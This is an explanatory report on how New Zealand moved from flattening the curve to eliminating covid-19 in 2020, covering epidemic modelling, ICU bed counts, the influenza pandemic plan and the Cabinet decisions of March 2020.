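# New Zealand's move from "flatten the curve" to eliminating covid-19 in 2020, and the part played by hospital capacity modelling

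## Epidemic models, hospital capacity and the choice of strategy

New Zealand entered the covid-19 pandemic in early 2020 with an influenza plan that aimed to slow an epidemic so that hospitals could cope. By mid-April the government aimed instead to end transmission within the country. The change was partly due to forecasts that an uncontrolled epidemic would send far more people to intensive care than the country could treat.

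Cabinet agreed on 23 March 2020 to put the whole country into lockdown within 48 hours, although New Zealand had only 102 confirmed cases and would not record its first death for another six days (Cumming, 2021, *Going hard and early*). Officials advised ministers in *COVID-19* (Office of the Prime Minister, 2020) that "flattening the curve", the approach then common in Europe and North America, "would still overwhelm our health system". They based this advice on epidemic calculations and the number of intensive care beds.

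### How infections multiply

Epidemiologists describe how an infection spreads with the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and nothing is done to control it. *New Zealand's elimination strategy for the COVID-19 pandemic* (Baker, Kvalsvig and colleagues, 2020) puts R0 at two to three for covid-19. The Ministry of Health's *Background and overview of approaches to COVID-19 pandemic control in Aotearoa/New Zealand* (2020), written by epidemiologists and public health doctors on secondment to the ministry, uses about 2.5, against 1.3 for influenza. It gives 4.4 days as the typical time between one case and the next in a chain of infection.

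With an R0 of 2.5 and a gap of 4.4 days between rounds of infection, 100 cases infect 250 people, who infect 625, and the next three rounds bring about 1,560, 3,900 and 9,800 new cases, all within 22 days. This growth is exponential, meaning that each round multiplies the last by the same factor. At this rate, cases would double in a little over three days. The Cabinet paper gave a slower rate, with cases doubling every five days once the virus was spreading in the community; early estimates often disagreed by this much. Even at the slower rate, 100 cases become 6,400 in a month and about 410,000 in two.

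Once control measures are in force, the same average is called Rc. The epidemic grows if Rc is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1, and the lower Rc is, the faster it shrinks. At an Rc of 0.9, 100 cases take about 44 rounds, or more than six months, to fall to one, compared with seven rounds, or about a month, at an Rc of 0.5. These are averages, and when only a few cases remain, chance can end a chain of infection early or keep it going.

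### From infections to an epidemic curve

Exponential growth cannot last, because fewer and fewer people are left to infect. An SEIR model includes that limit. It divides the population into four groups: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, and recovered. It calculates each day's new infections by multiplying the number of infectious people, the number each would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and the share of the population still susceptible. Newly infected people move from the susceptible group to the exposed group, become infectious after a few days, and recover a few days later. R0 is the number each infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, multiplied by the number of days they are infectious, so half a person a day for five days gives an R0 of 2.5.

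At the start of an epidemic, nearly everyone is susceptible and cases grow almost exponentially. Once 60 per cent of people have caught the virus, an infected person who would have infected 2.5 others at the start infects only one, because only 40 per cent of those others are still susceptible. The number of people carrying the infection peaks at this point, which epidemiologists call the herd immunity threshold. The ministry team used the general formula for the threshold, 1 − 1/R0, to get 60 per cent for covid-19 and 23 per cent for influenza.

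An epidemic overshoots the herd immunity threshold because many people are still infectious when it is reached, and each of them infects nearly one other person. In the simplest SEIR model with an R0 of 2.5, about 89 per cent of the population eventually catches the virus. The ministry team put the figure for an uncontrolled epidemic at up to 90 per cent.

The model treats control measures as a cut in the daily rate of infection. A 40 per cent cut, kept in place throughout, brings Rc down to 1.5. The epidemic still happens, but more slowly. The share of the population carrying the virus at the peak drops from about 23 per cent to about 6 per cent, and the share infected by the end drops from 89 per cent to 58 per cent, which is nearly enough immunity to prevent a second wave when the measures are lifted. A 70 per cent cut brings Rc down to 0.75, so infections fall from the first day. But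 almost everybody stays susceptible, and the epidemic can start again from any remaining or imported case as soon as people go back to normal life.

### From infections to hospital beds

Hospital planners need a further step because only some infected people become ill enough to need a bed. They take the curve of new infections, apply the shares who need hospital and intensive care unit (ICU) treatment, and allow for the time people take to deteriorate. They then use length of stay to convert admissions into occupied beds. Haywood's review of how rich countries coped, *Lessons from the COVID-19 critical care surge*, cites reports from early 2020 that 5 per cent of infected patients needed critical care. The ministry team gave an average ICU stay of 15 days in Italy. On those figures, 1,000 infections a day lead to 50 ICU admissions a day and soon to 750 occupied ICU beds.

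Hospital bed use peaks later than infections and falls more slowly. By the time an ICU begins to fill, the infections that will fill it for the next couple of weeks have already happened. Governments therefore wanted forecasts, and Haywood reports that 95 per cent of the OECD countries that answered a 2022 survey had used them to plan hospital resources. Canada, for instance, fed case numbers from an epidemic model into a model of hospital demand, and used a third model to compare demand for critical drugs with stocks.

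Any error in a model's inputs affects its forecast of the beds needed. If the true share needing intensive care is 1 per cent and the modeller enters 5, the forecast is five times too high. The early figures were open to such errors because they came from observational studies of a new disease and testing missed many mild infections. Haywood adds that nobody could be sure how well figures from one country applied to another.

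Extra beds delay a shortage only briefly when demand grows exponentially. If demand doubles every five days, a hospital that doubles its ICU capacity gains five days. In a standard classification given by Haywood, a major surge adds 200 per cent to normal capacity and involves significant changes to the standard of care. Tripling capacity in this way would gain about eight days. Once there are more patients than staff can handle, more of them die. According to Haywood, the death rate among those infected more than doubled in some places.

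### The capacity line

The "flatten the curve" chart shows patient numbers over time as two curves, a tall, narrow one without controls and a low, wide one with them. A horizontal line marks how many patients hospitals can manage. The tall curve rises far above the line, while the low one stays under it. The OECD policy brief *Beyond containment* describes the aim as spreading infections over time to lower the peak in demand for care.

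An early New Zealand version is the McGuinness Institute's *Distancing Strategy* (2020), a one-page graphic that the Wellington think tank dated 11 March. It includes measures that would lower the curve, such as stopping big events and having people work from home, and others that would raise the line of hospital capacity, such as turning private hospitals over to covid-19 patients.

"Flatten the curve" charts are usually sketches without numbers on either axis, so the artist can draw the low curve under the line for hospital capacity without working out how long the epidemic would have to last. Drawing it this way assumes that a country can stay under the line and still get through the epidemic in a tolerable time, which depends on how many beds it has and how many of the infected need one.

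New Zealand had few intensive care unit (ICU) beds for its population. According to the OECD, the average across 34 member countries in 2019 was 14.1 ICU beds per 100,000 people. The Czech Republic had 43 and Estonia 38. New Zealand had fewer than 4, among the three lowest with Costa Rica and Mexico. The *Critical Care Infrastructure National Service Plan* (2022), from the national health agency Te Whatu Ora, gives 3.6 for New Zealand and 9.4 for Australia.

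Planners at Te Whatu Ora advise caution with such comparisons because countries count different kinds of bed, and part of Australia's lead comes from private hospitals. The planners also found no clear link between more beds per head and better health. The count also depends on staffing. In October 2021 New Zealand had staff for about 186 ICU beds under normal working, and equipment for up to 500 if hospitals switched to crisis staffing. Official counts in March 2020 ranged from 221 to 500 for similar reasons.

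A rough calculation shows what these numbers mean for flattening the curve. Suppose New Zealand had tried to reach the 60 per cent threshold, about 3 million people, at a steady rate that kept its ICU beds exactly full. With stays of 15 days, it would have needed this long:

| ICU beds for covid-19 patients | If 5% of the infected need ICU | If 1% need ICU |
|---|---|---|
| 180 (New Zealand's 3.6 per 100,000) | 34 years | 6.8 years |
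| 500 (the highest count of March 2020) | 12 years | 2.5 years |
| 705 (the OECD average of 14.1 per 100,000) | 8.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 2,150 (the Czech 43 per 100,000) | 2.9 years | 7 months |

All of these times are too short, because they leave no intensive care beds for other patients and assume a perfectly even flow of infections. Officials told Cabinet that vaccines and treatments might be 12 to 18 months away. Only a country with the Czech Republic's level of bed provision and the lower rate of severe illness would have finished before then. New Zealand's shortage of beds made the problem worse, but average provision would not have solved it. The share of infected people who need intensive care matters as much as the number of beds. Cutting that share to a fifth would shorten the time as much as having five times as many beds. In March 2020, estimates of that share were still very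 uncertain.

Under a strategy of flattening the curve, fewer of the infected might need a hospital bed if older and sicker people stayed apart while healthy people caught the virus. The ministry team considered this option, which it called "sequestration". Because the protected groups would remain susceptible, 70 to 80 per cent of the healthy population would have to catch the virus for infections to reach 60 per cent of the whole population. The team expected overloaded hospitals and extensive additional deaths, with a higher risk for Māori, more of whom already had other illnesses. No one yet knew how long immunity would last.

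Governments with few intensive care beds did not all choose the same strategy. The OECD's *Hospital beds and occupancy* still lists both New Zealand and Sweden with fewer than 5 per 100,000 people in 2023, when the OECD average had risen to 17. Sweden chose a light form of flattening the curve in March 2020, though by 6 April the ministry team thought Sweden was tightening its controls.

### Mitigation, suppression and elimination

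"Flattening the curve" is the popular name for mitigation, which the Cabinet paper of 23 March contrasted with "suppression". Elimination is a third aim, and people who took part in the decisions have since disagreed about when New Zealand adopted it.

| | Aim | What brings it to an end | What it needs at the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation | Let the epidemic run at a slowed pace, so that hospitals can cope | Immunity in the population, after one long wave | Little, once the virus is spreading locally; closure only delays the start |
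| Suppression | Hold infections very low with strong controls, without expecting to reach zero | A vaccine or treatment, or the point at which the country can no longer keep the controls up | Restrictions on entry, and isolation of people who arrive |
| Elimination | End transmission within the country and stamp out later imported outbreaks | Transmission at home ends early; the border regime waits for a vaccine or treatment | Tight management of every arrival, for as long as the virus circulates abroad |

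The documents of the time do not name the strategies consistently. The ministry team used "suppression" to mean a series of small, deliberate peaks, which officials would start and stop by loosening and tightening controls, possibly until the population was immune. The team called the policy of keeping R at 1 or less "sustained stamp it out", which is closer to what Cabinet had in mind. Some papers use "eradication" to mean elimination. In slides for One Health Aotearoa (2020), the epidemiologist Michael Baker defines elimination as zero cases in a country or region, as with measles or polio, and eradication as zero cases worldwide, as with smallpox.

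The New Zealand academics David Skegg and Philip Hill point out in Scimex's *NZ scientists argue global Covid-19 elimination is achievable* that covid-19 elimination has no internationally agreed definition. They suggest one that allows for outbreaks, as long as each eventually dies out and no widespread transmission continues.

Differences in Rc explain why the strategies need different border controls. Under mitigation, thousands of people catch the virus within the country each day, so a few infected travellers add almost nothing. Under suppression, each infected traveller who is missed starts a chain of infections that dies out, because the controls hold Rc below 1. The chain averages about two cases in all if Rc is 0.5, and about ten if it is 0.9. The main advantage of elimination over suppression is that a country can lift most of its domestic controls. But Rc then rises back towards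 2.5 in a population with almost no immunity, and one missed case can start a full epidemic.

For this reason, *New Zealand's COVID-19 elimination strategy* (Baker, Kvalsvig and Verrall, 2020) lists highly effective border controls, contact tracing and quarantine among the requirements for elimination. Few countries could close themselves off to that degree. New Zealand has no land borders, and the ministry team listed this first among the country's special considerations for pandemic control.

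## January to 16 March 2020: the influenza plan and the first projections

When covid-19 began to spread abroad in January 2020, New Zealand officials turned to the Ministry of Health's *New Zealand Influenza Pandemic Plan* (2017). The ministry had planned for influenza, which it considered the most likely cause of a large health emergency, but thought the same approach could reasonably apply to other respiratory diseases such as SARS, a coronavirus disease that broke out in Asia in 2002. The 2017 document remained the national plan until July 2024, when the ministry replaced it with an interim pandemic plan.

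### The 2017 influenza plan

The plan has six phases, each with a likely trigger and an objective.

| Phase | Likely trigger | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Plan For It | Influenza at its normal seasonal level | Prepare to reduce the impact of a pandemic |
| Keep It Out | A new virus spreading steadily between people in two or more other countries | Prevent the virus from arriving, or delay it as long as possible |
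| Stamp It Out | A case in New Zealand | Control or eliminate any clusters |
| Manage It | Clusters in several places, or clusters out of control | Reduce the impact on the population |
| Manage It: Post-Peak | A falling number of cases | Speed up recovery and prepare for another wave |
| Recover From It | A vaccinated population, or the end of the pandemic in New Zealand | Restore health, communities and services |

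During Stamp It Out, public health staff isolate each case, trace the contacts, ask them to stay at home and give them antiviral drugs. Officials can also close schools and restrict gatherings in an affected area. In Manage It, they turn to measures for the whole population, such as working from home and limits on public transport. The planners suggested that this change might come when 15 per cent of people (then more than 700,000) had caught the virus, or when the death rate had doubled.

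The planners saw some chance of containing the virus. They noted the World Health Organization's view that continental countries with many land borders cannot prevent a pandemic from spreading, but that an isolated island nation might keep the virus out or delay it. They thought that public health staff could keep stamping out clusters for many months if border controls were strict, there were few imported cases and the virus was not very infectious.

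Once the virus had spread widely, they wrote, measures to reduce spread "may have little effect", and isolating every patient would waste scarce staff and disrupt society. Even before then, a shortage of skilled staff might limit an intensive effort to a few weeks. If the first sign of the pandemic was a large outbreak, the country was to go straight to the Manage It phase. Getting back to zero cases was not an objective of any later phase.

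Antivirals and vaccines shaped this thinking. New Zealand kept a national reserve of influenza antivirals, and modelling had suggested that isolation and quarantine would work better if contacts also took the drugs. The planners also expected a vaccine, but mass vaccination was unlikely to start until at least six months after the WHO declared a pandemic. They advised putting more effort into containment if the vaccine came late, or if the virus was severe and spread fast, "in order to flatten the pandemic curve and spread the impact", so Keep It Out and Stamp It Out were partly meant to flatten the curve.

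The planners based their standard scenario on the influenza pandemic of 1918, with 40 per cent of the population falling ill within eight weeks and 2 per cent of those people dying. About 38,000 people would die, 23,500 in the fourth week alone. New Zealand normally has about 600 deaths a week from all causes. The planners stressed that this was not a prediction. A wave of that size and speed would overwhelm hospitals whatever they did, and much of the plan concerns care outside them, through telephone advice, temporary assessment centres and families nursing the sick at home.

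Officials had already practised for a pandemic. The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Exercise Pomare Post Exercise Report* (2018) describes a November 2017 workshop on the border and containment measures needed to delay pandemic influenza, and a March 2018 workshop on the two Manage It phases.

Baker and colleagues, who argued for elimination in April 2020, thought the plan right for its purpose. They wrote that nobody expected to halt pandemic influenza except by closing the border completely, which had protected some Pacific islands. One piece of advice in the plan also suited a stronger response. It was to apply border controls firmly at first, because "measures can always be relaxed", while a government that waits may lose the chance to tighten them.

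### The briefing of 10 March

New Zealand reported its first case on 28 February. By 10 March there were five, linked to travel to Iran and northern Italy, and the virus had passed between members of two families. The New Zealand Government's *Public health modelling and scenarios A3*, a one-page briefing for ministers, described the country as still in the Keep It Out phase "with some 'stamp it out' activity". New Zealand had closed its border to foreign travellers from mainland China and Iran, and it asked people arriving from South Korea and northern Italy to isolate themselves.

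Officials had found no evidence of community spread. ESR, the government institute that monitors infectious disease, judged widespread outbreaks unlikely on the evidence then available. That evidence was limited because, as Baker and colleagues later pointed out, laboratories could do few tests at first and concentrated on people who had travelled, so they were likely to miss infections caught within New Zealand.

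The officials took their worst-case planning figures from two other governments. In Britain's "reasonable worst case", 80 per cent of the population would be infected and a fifth of the workforce would be off sick at the peak. In Australia's "severe" scenario, 70 per cent would be infected over ten months. Of those infected, 14 per cent would go to hospital, 5 per cent would need intensive care and 3 per cent would die.

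The sheet as released gives no equivalent totals for New Zealand. Applied to a population of 5 million, the Australian scenario would mean 3.5 million infections, 490,000 people in hospital, 175,000 in intensive care and 105,000 deaths. With stays of 15 days, the intensive care patients would fill about 8,600 beds at a time, even if they arrived at a steady rate over the ten months. The highest official count of New Zealand's ICU beds that month was 500.

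The death rate was just as uncertain. Officials listed figures from 0.65 per cent in South Korea to 4.25 per cent in Italy, and added that Britain's chief medical officer was fairly confident that 1 per cent was the upper limit.

The scenarios appear as lines on a chart of national income from 2020 to 2023. In the worst, the virus spreads extensively in New Zealand and abroad. Milder scenarios have a moderate outbreak or only a few short chains of infection. In another, the virus spreads worldwide while New Zealand keeps it out and stamps out any cases that get in, at a "heavy economic cost through isolation". Ministers therefore had something close to elimination in front of them two weeks before lockdown, as one of several possible futures. The slogan at the foot of the page, "Keep it out, then slow it down", described a different approach.

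### Self-isolation for arrivals

Four days later the government extended its border controls to almost the whole world. Officials from six agencies made the case for this in *Further advice on strengthening border measures for COVID-19* (2020), a briefing from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment. They described the existing border measures as "aimed at slowing but not stopping the spread of the virus". These measures were meant to keep severe cases within the health system's capacity and to gain time to prepare.

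The briefing lists what the health system could do in the next 30 days, including more laboratory testing, support for family doctors, influenza vaccination for people over 65 and restrictions on visitors to rest homes. After that, the officials wrote, ministers might need to be ready to lift the border measures, even though the pandemic would probably be worse abroad. They reasoned that New Zealand would by then be as ready as it could be, and that further delay would add to the economic damage without a matching benefit. This makes sense if an epidemic is coming anyway, but lifting the border measures while the virus was spreading faster overseas would have defeated the purpose of an elimination strategy.

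Cabinet accepted most of the package on 14 March. Officials had recommended exempting travellers from Australia and the Pacific from self-isolation unless they had symptoms, but Cabinet exempted only those from the Pacific, according to the minute from the Office of the Prime Minister. From 11.59 pm on 15 March, everyone else entering the country, including New Zealanders, had to isolate themselves for 14 days, except air and marine crew who had taken precautions. The rule was to last 16 days, with a review by 30 March. Cabinet also banned cruise ships and introduced health checks for people leaving for the Pacific islands.

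Jacinda Ardern, the prime minister, announced the decision on the afternoon of 14 March, when the country had six confirmed cases. The news site The Spinoff reported that she held up a print-out of its "flatten the curve" graphic, by the microbiologist Siouxsie Wiles and the cartoonist Toby Morris. She explained that flattening the curve "doesn't mean you have no cases". To explain mitigation, she also said that New Zealand must "go hard" and "go early", words that people later associated with elimination.

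### How CovidSIM works

While ministers were deciding on the border, researchers at the University of Otago in Wellington were modelling an epidemic for the Ministry of Health using CovidSIM, a free online model from Germany. Some of CovidSIM's developers had earlier built InfluSim, an influenza model for health authorities with more than 1,000 equations (Eichner, Schwehm and colleagues (2007), *The influenza pandemic preparedness planning tool InfluSim*). CovidSIM is much smaller. Its developers later explained in words how it works (Schneider, Ngwa and colleagues (2020), *The COVID-19 pandemic preparedness simulation tool*), and the Otago team printed the equations in the appendix to its report of 23 March (Wilson, Telfar Barnard and colleagues (2020), *Potential Health Impacts from the COVID-19 Pandemic for New Zealand*).

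CovidSIM is an SEIR model with an extra infectious stage. A person who catches the virus spends an average of four days infected but not yet infectious. They then spend one day in a "prodromal" period, when they are half as infectious as they will be later and have no typical symptoms. The main infectious period lasts ten days, with or without symptoms. The person then either recovers, with permanent immunity, or dies.

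The model divides R0 by 10.5 to get the daily rate of infection, β, because each person has the equivalent of 10.5 fully infectious days, counting the prodromal day as half. With an R0 of 2.0, an infectious person infects about 0.19 others a day when nobody is immune. The Otago researchers also let R0 vary with the seasons, from 25 per cent above its average in mid-July to 25 per cent below it in mid-January.

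In a simple SEIR model, people leave each group at a constant rate. If newly infected people take four days on average to become infectious, 22 per cent do so within a day and 14 per cent are still waiting after eight days. Real infections vary less than this. CovidSIM therefore splits each of the three periods into 16 short stages that people pass through in order. For the four-day period, each stage lasts six hours on average. The total time follows an Erlang distribution. Its standard deviation is only a quarter of the average because the random variations in the 16 stages largely cancel out, so hardly anyone becomes infectious within a day or takes more than eight days.

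**New infections.** With those pieces in place, the number of people infected each day is:

(1 − c) × S/N × [½β × P + β × (I − W − h × H)] + infections from abroad

S/N is the share of the population still susceptible. P is the number of people in the prodromal period, and I is the number in the main infectious period. W is the number in isolation wards, H is the number isolating at home, and h is the share of contacts that home isolation prevents. The letter c stands for "general contact reduction".

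**Contact reduction** is a single number that covers everything from handwashing to closed schools and travel bans. Entering 50 per cent halves all transmission within the country for as long as the setting lasts. With an R0 of 2.5, stopping the epidemic from growing takes a reduction of more than 60 per cent, or 68 per cent in mid-winter. The model does not show which measures would add up to 60 per cent.

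Schneider and colleagues modelled a 75 per cent cut in contacts for 30 days, using figures for Austria. Without seasonal changes, the peak came later but was just as high, and the number of deaths was the same, because almost everyone was still susceptible when the controls ended.

The user chooses what share of people with symptoms are isolated. These people go to hospital isolation wards, where they infect nobody, until the wards are full. Later cases isolate at home, which prevents only some of their contacts. In its report of 23 March, the Otago team allowed for 1,500 ward places, about a tenth of the country's hospital beds, and assumed that home isolation would halve transmission.

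Those places would soon fill. If two thirds of infected people develop symptoms and half of those go into isolation, the wards fill when about 4,500 people are infectious at once, fewer than one New Zealander in a thousand. With an R0 of 2.5, isolation on this scale holds the average number of people each case infects to about 1.7 while the wards have room. That is early in an outbreak, when it is hardest to detect. As the epidemic outgrows the wards, the average rises towards 2.1.

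The model uses fixed percentages to calculate the numbers of hospital patients, ICU patients and deaths, so its death rate stays the same even if 2,000 patients need beds and only 500 are available. The numbers of patients and deaths do not affect the course of the modelled epidemic.

The Otago team compared CovidSIM with a model that researchers at the University of Melbourne had built separately, and the results were very similar. This was a useful check on the equations, though wrong inputs would cause the same errors in both models. CovidSIM also tracks averages and leaves out chance, so the number of infected people can shrink to a fraction of a person without ever reaching zero, and new infections keep arriving from abroad. The model can estimate how far controls would delay or shrink an epidemic, but not the probability that they would end transmission altogether.

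### The Otago projections of 13 and 16 March

The ministry commissioned the Otago modelling to understand the possible health effects and "to inform the response strategy" (New Zealand Ministry of Health, 2020). It stressed that the results were possible scenarios, not predictions. It had also commissioned a report, dated 6 March, on border controls that might prevent or delay the arrival of the virus.

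The first of the two March reports, dated the 13th, looked at ways to lower the epidemic curve or push it into the following year, when a vaccine might be available. It also warned that Māori and Pacific peoples would probably suffer more, as they had in earlier pandemics. The ministry then asked for a breakdown by age. Wilson and Baker (2020) delivered it on 16 March in *Potential Age-Specific Health Impacts from Uncontrolled Spread of the COVID-19 Pandemic*. They assumed that five infected people a day would arrive from 1 April and that nobody would do anything to stop the spread. They called this scenario unrealistic but useful as a baseline.

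The ministry chose the most important inputs itself. Wilson and Baker used its figures, and listed other estimates beside them.

| Input | Ministry's figure | Other estimates cited by Wilson and Baker |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 1.5 and 2.0 | 2.0 to 2.5 (WHO); an average of 3.28 across 12 early studies |
| Sick people who need hospital | 3% | 3%, 5% and 12% in American modelling; 18.5% in a large Chinese study |
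| Hospital patients who need intensive care | 15% | 25% in the same Chinese study; 11% in a small group in Singapore |
| Sick people who die | 0.25% | 0.8% to 0.9% in China outside Hubei province |

Nearly all of the ministry's figures were at or near the optimistic end. The higher figures were open to doubt, because doctors in China had probably missed many mild cases and some countries put mild cases in hospital just to isolate them. But the ministry's two values for R0 were harder to justify, because the higher one, 2.0, was the bottom of the WHO's range.

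The researchers supplied the other inputs, including the share of infected people who develop symptoms (82 per cent), which they took from an outbreak on the cruise ship *Diamond Princess*.

| Result over the whole epidemic | R0 of 1.5 | R0 of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| People with symptoms | 2.68 million | 3.59 million |
| Needing hospital | 92,500 | 124,000 |
| Needing intensive care | 14,400 | 19,400 |
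| Needing a ventilator | 6,480 | 8,690 |
| Deaths | 8,190 | 10,983 |

People aged 65 and over accounted for 87 per cent of the deaths. The totals are somewhat higher than those calculated from the ministry's overall percentages. When its figures for each age group are applied to New Zealand's population, 3.5 per cent of sick people go to hospital and 0.31 per cent die. The winter rise in R0 also increased the share of the population infected to about 66 per cent in the milder scenario and 88 per cent in the more severe one, compared with 58 and 80 per cent in the simplest SEIR model.

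In the Otago results, about 0.44 per cent of infected people needed intensive care, far below the 5 per cent in the borrowed Australian scenario. Within a week, New Zealand officials had worked with both figures. They had no reason to find the Otago death toll shocking, because their own plan was built around 38,000 deaths. Wilson and Baker called the burden "large, but not unprecedented", since the 1918 pandemic had killed 0.8 per cent of the population and 0.22 per cent would die in their worse scenario.

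Even with the ministry's optimistic inputs, an uncontrolled epidemic would have far exceeded intensive care capacity. Wilson and Baker gave the example of Wellington's ICU, which treated about 1,700 patients a year and served roughly a tenth of the country. In the worse scenario, it would receive more than 1,900 covid-19 patients within a few months, on top of its usual work. They did not compare demand with the number of beds nationally. But if each patient stayed 15 days, 500 beds constantly filled with covid-19 patients would need 14 months to treat everyone in the milder scenario and 19 months in the worse one. The researchers warned that deaths could rise substantially above their estimates if intensive care was overwhelmed.

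They thought the results might justify "very intensive control measures". In case containment failed, they suggested moving medical consultations online, offering "safe havens" to people at high risk and deciding when to suspend planned surgery, which accounted for 40 per cent of admissions to Wellington's ICU. They also wanted the country to keep investing in containment, because strong enough containment might hold down the peak until a vaccine arrived.

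### Doubts about the influenza plan

The main evidence that a country could do better than flatten the curve came from China. From 16 to 24 February, a joint WHO-China mission studied the response there and called it perhaps "the most ambitious, agile, and aggressive disease containment effort in history". The Otago reports of 16 and 23 March both cited the mission as evidence that intensive controls could work. The Ministry of Health later named the mission as one of its key sources, along with Imperial College London's modelling, according to The Spinoff's *‘Clear warning of consequences’: Ministry of Health releases Covid-19 models*.

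China had pushed back an epidemic that was already large. Under New Zealand's influenza plan, a country in that position would have given up on containment and moved to the Manage It phase. Wilson and Baker accepted that other countries might not be able to copy all of China's methods, but pointed out that Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan had also had success with intensive containment. Baker and colleagues later added that many Asian countries had learned from SARS, which had had little influence on disease control planning in New Zealand.

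Covid-19's longer incubation period was also an argument for contact tracing and quarantine. The median is five to six days, compared with one to three for influenza. By the time someone tests positive for influenza, the people they infected may already be passing it on, but with covid-19 health workers have a few more days to find and quarantine those people. Wilson and Baker cited a modelling study in which very effective tracing and isolation were enough, in most scenarios, to control a new outbreak within three months.

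Other features of the virus made containment harder. Its R0 was higher than influenza's, so tracers had to prevent a larger share of infections. On 13 March Wiles wrote about new research suggesting that some people could pass on the virus for up to three days before they had symptoms, which would use up much of the extra time. Baker and colleagues conceded that tracing would probably work only if it was fast.

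Elimination would also have changed the order of the response. Under the influenza plan, officials added stronger, more disruptive measures as the epidemic grew. Baker and colleagues wanted the strong measures at the start, while there were few chains of infection to break.

In April, when the country was already in lockdown, they recalled that support for elimination had been growing by mid-March, but they were advocates of it themselves. Baker and Wilson's advice to the ministry on 16 March was more cautious. It called for intense containment in the hope of holding the epidemic down until there was a vaccine, but did not propose ending transmission in New Zealand.

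## 17 and 18 March: counting beds and comparing strategies

By 16 March the Ministry of Health had projections of how many New Zealanders might need intensive care, but no firm count of the beds. Officials gave ministers an inventory of the health system on 17 March and a one-page comparison of mitigation and suppression on 18 March.

### The inventory of 17 March

The inventory takes up one page of the New Zealand government's *Systems architecture (Health System preparedness)* (2020). Officials listed what hospitals, laboratories and public health staff could do that day and what they should be able to do within a month.

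| | On 17 March | Within a month |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 249 beds in public hospitals, including high dependency units | A count of beds in private hospitals |
| Ventilators | Not known; a survey had gone to every public ICU | More ventilators, and a count of private ones |
| Testing | 700 tests a day | 1,500 a day by 22 March |
| Contact tracing | About 10 active cases | 50 cases a day |
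| Masks | 18 million in central stores | A confirmed figure for hospitals' own reserves |
| Hospital planning | Local pandemic plans in use since 14 March | Plans for several scenarios, including a reasonable worst case |

Contact tracers were already over their limit. When the government released the page in May, the public broadcaster RNZ noted that New Zealand had announced 11 confirmed and two probable cases on the day officials wrote it. The ministry took over case tracing from 18 March to relieve the regional public health units.

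Laboratories had more spare capacity, but doctors had sent them few samples. Michael Baker said the country had tested an average of 11 people a day from the end of January until recently, and he worried that the virus could be spreading unnoticed. Ardern told Parliament that the average was misleading, because a country with no cases does not need many tests.

Some of the figures were very rough. Officials expected the masks to last 82 days with hospitals full and every "medic" using two a day. That estimate implies about 110,000 medics, which is the entire regulated health workforce. Officials also assumed an R0 of 2.2, while the Otago team had just run its model with 1.5 and 2.0 at the ministry's request.

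### Why the bed counts differ

In a letter of 2 March, the McGuinness Institute (2020) had asked the government how many ICU beds with ventilators the country had. It quoted a 2018 count of 251 from the Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society. The Ministry of Health (2020) refused the request on 25 March, saying that answering it and seven other questions would take too much manual research during a pandemic. In reply to another request, the ministry said that it did not normally keep a regular count of ICU beds, and that the number changed daily with local need, planning and staffing.

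Several counts were therefore in circulation at once.

| Date | Beds | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 251 | ICU beds, including those in private hospitals |
| 17 March 2020 | 249 | ICU and high dependency beds in public hospitals |
| About 18 March | 176 | ICU beds in public hospitals |
| About 18 March | 233 | Those 176, plus 57 high dependency and cardiac beds |
| 20 March | 153 | ICU beds in public hospitals |
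| 20 March | 233 | Those 153, plus space and equipment for another 80 patients |
| 20 March | 563 | Those 233, plus 330 bed spaces elsewhere in public hospitals |
| 29 April | 358 | "ICU-capable" beds in public hospitals |

Much of the disagreement comes from high dependency units, which look after patients too ill for an ordinary ward but who may not need a ventilator. The NZ Herald, which published the ministry's figures of 176 and 57, noted that some of these units could not take the ventilators needed for severe covid-19. The ministry soon counted 153 ICU beds in its survey, with room for 80 more. Both pairs add up to 233, so officials may have sorted the same beds in two ways.

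The largest total, 563 bed spaces, depends on changing how hospitals work. RNZ's *153 intensive care beds in country* (2020) reports that the survey found 231 spaces outside intensive care that could take a ventilated patient, and another 99 that hospitals could convert, for instance in gastroenterology units. According to the NZ Herald, public hospitals had 520 ventilators for the 563 spaces, but 237 of them were anaesthetic machines. If hospitals kept those machines in their operating theatres for urgent surgery, 283 ventilators would remain.

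Staffing was a tighter limit. Andrew Stapleton, a committee chair at the College of Intensive Care Medicine, told the Herald that a ventilated patient needs one nurse at all times, with "no exceptions". If a nurse works five eight-hour shifts a week, keeping one bed open around the clock takes more than four nurses. On that basis, 153 beds need about 640 nurses and 563 beds need about 2,400, with no allowance for illness among them. The Otago Daily Times' *Long read* reports an estimate that the actual number of ICU beds varied between "170-odd" and "220-odd", depending on how many nurses were available.

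Hospitals were trying to raise that limit. Craig Carr, the New Zealand chair of the intensive care society, said they were racing to triple the number of staff who could use ICU equipment. They looked for doctors who had worked in intensive care during their training, and gave nurse educators two-day courses so that they could teach their colleagues. By early May, the government had also ordered 397 ventilators from abroad, according to RNZ (2020).

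### The comparison of 18 March

On 18 March, sixteen ministers met as the Ad Hoc Cabinet Committee on COVID-19 Response, which Ardern chaired and which could make decisions on Cabinet's behalf. According to the committee's minute, they noted a one-page A3 briefing titled *COVID-19 Mitigation versus Suppression* and agreed that the government would "continue to adopt a suppression strategy, aimed at preventing widespread outbreaks". The strategy would require border restrictions, intense testing, aggressive contact tracing, and stringent self-isolation and quarantine.

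The word "continue" is odd here because four days earlier officials had described the border measures as a way to slow the virus rather than stop it, and Ardern had held up a chart of a flattened curve. The committee also committed itself to aggressive contact tracing one day after officials had put the country's tracing capacity at 10 cases.

The ministers asked for further advice on ICU capacity, staff, ventilators and protective equipment. They had therefore chosen suppression before they knew how many patients the hospitals could ventilate. The survey results reached them later that week.

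RNZ reported projections for three strategies, which it attributed to a "health system preparedness document" from mid-March. If nobody did anything to slow the virus, 3.6 million people would develop symptoms, more than 124,000 would go to hospital and 19,400 would need intensive care. With some public health measures, 2.7 million would develop symptoms and 14,400 would need intensive care. Under suppression, with longer and tougher measures, infections would hover around the capacity of the health system.

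The projections of infections almost certainly come from the A3. The inventory of 17 March has "Health System preparedness" in its title but contains no such projections. The committee's minute lists the A3 under the same heading, and RNZ's three strategies fit the A3's title. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) lists the A3 and the inventory as separate documents, both released on 8 May 2020.

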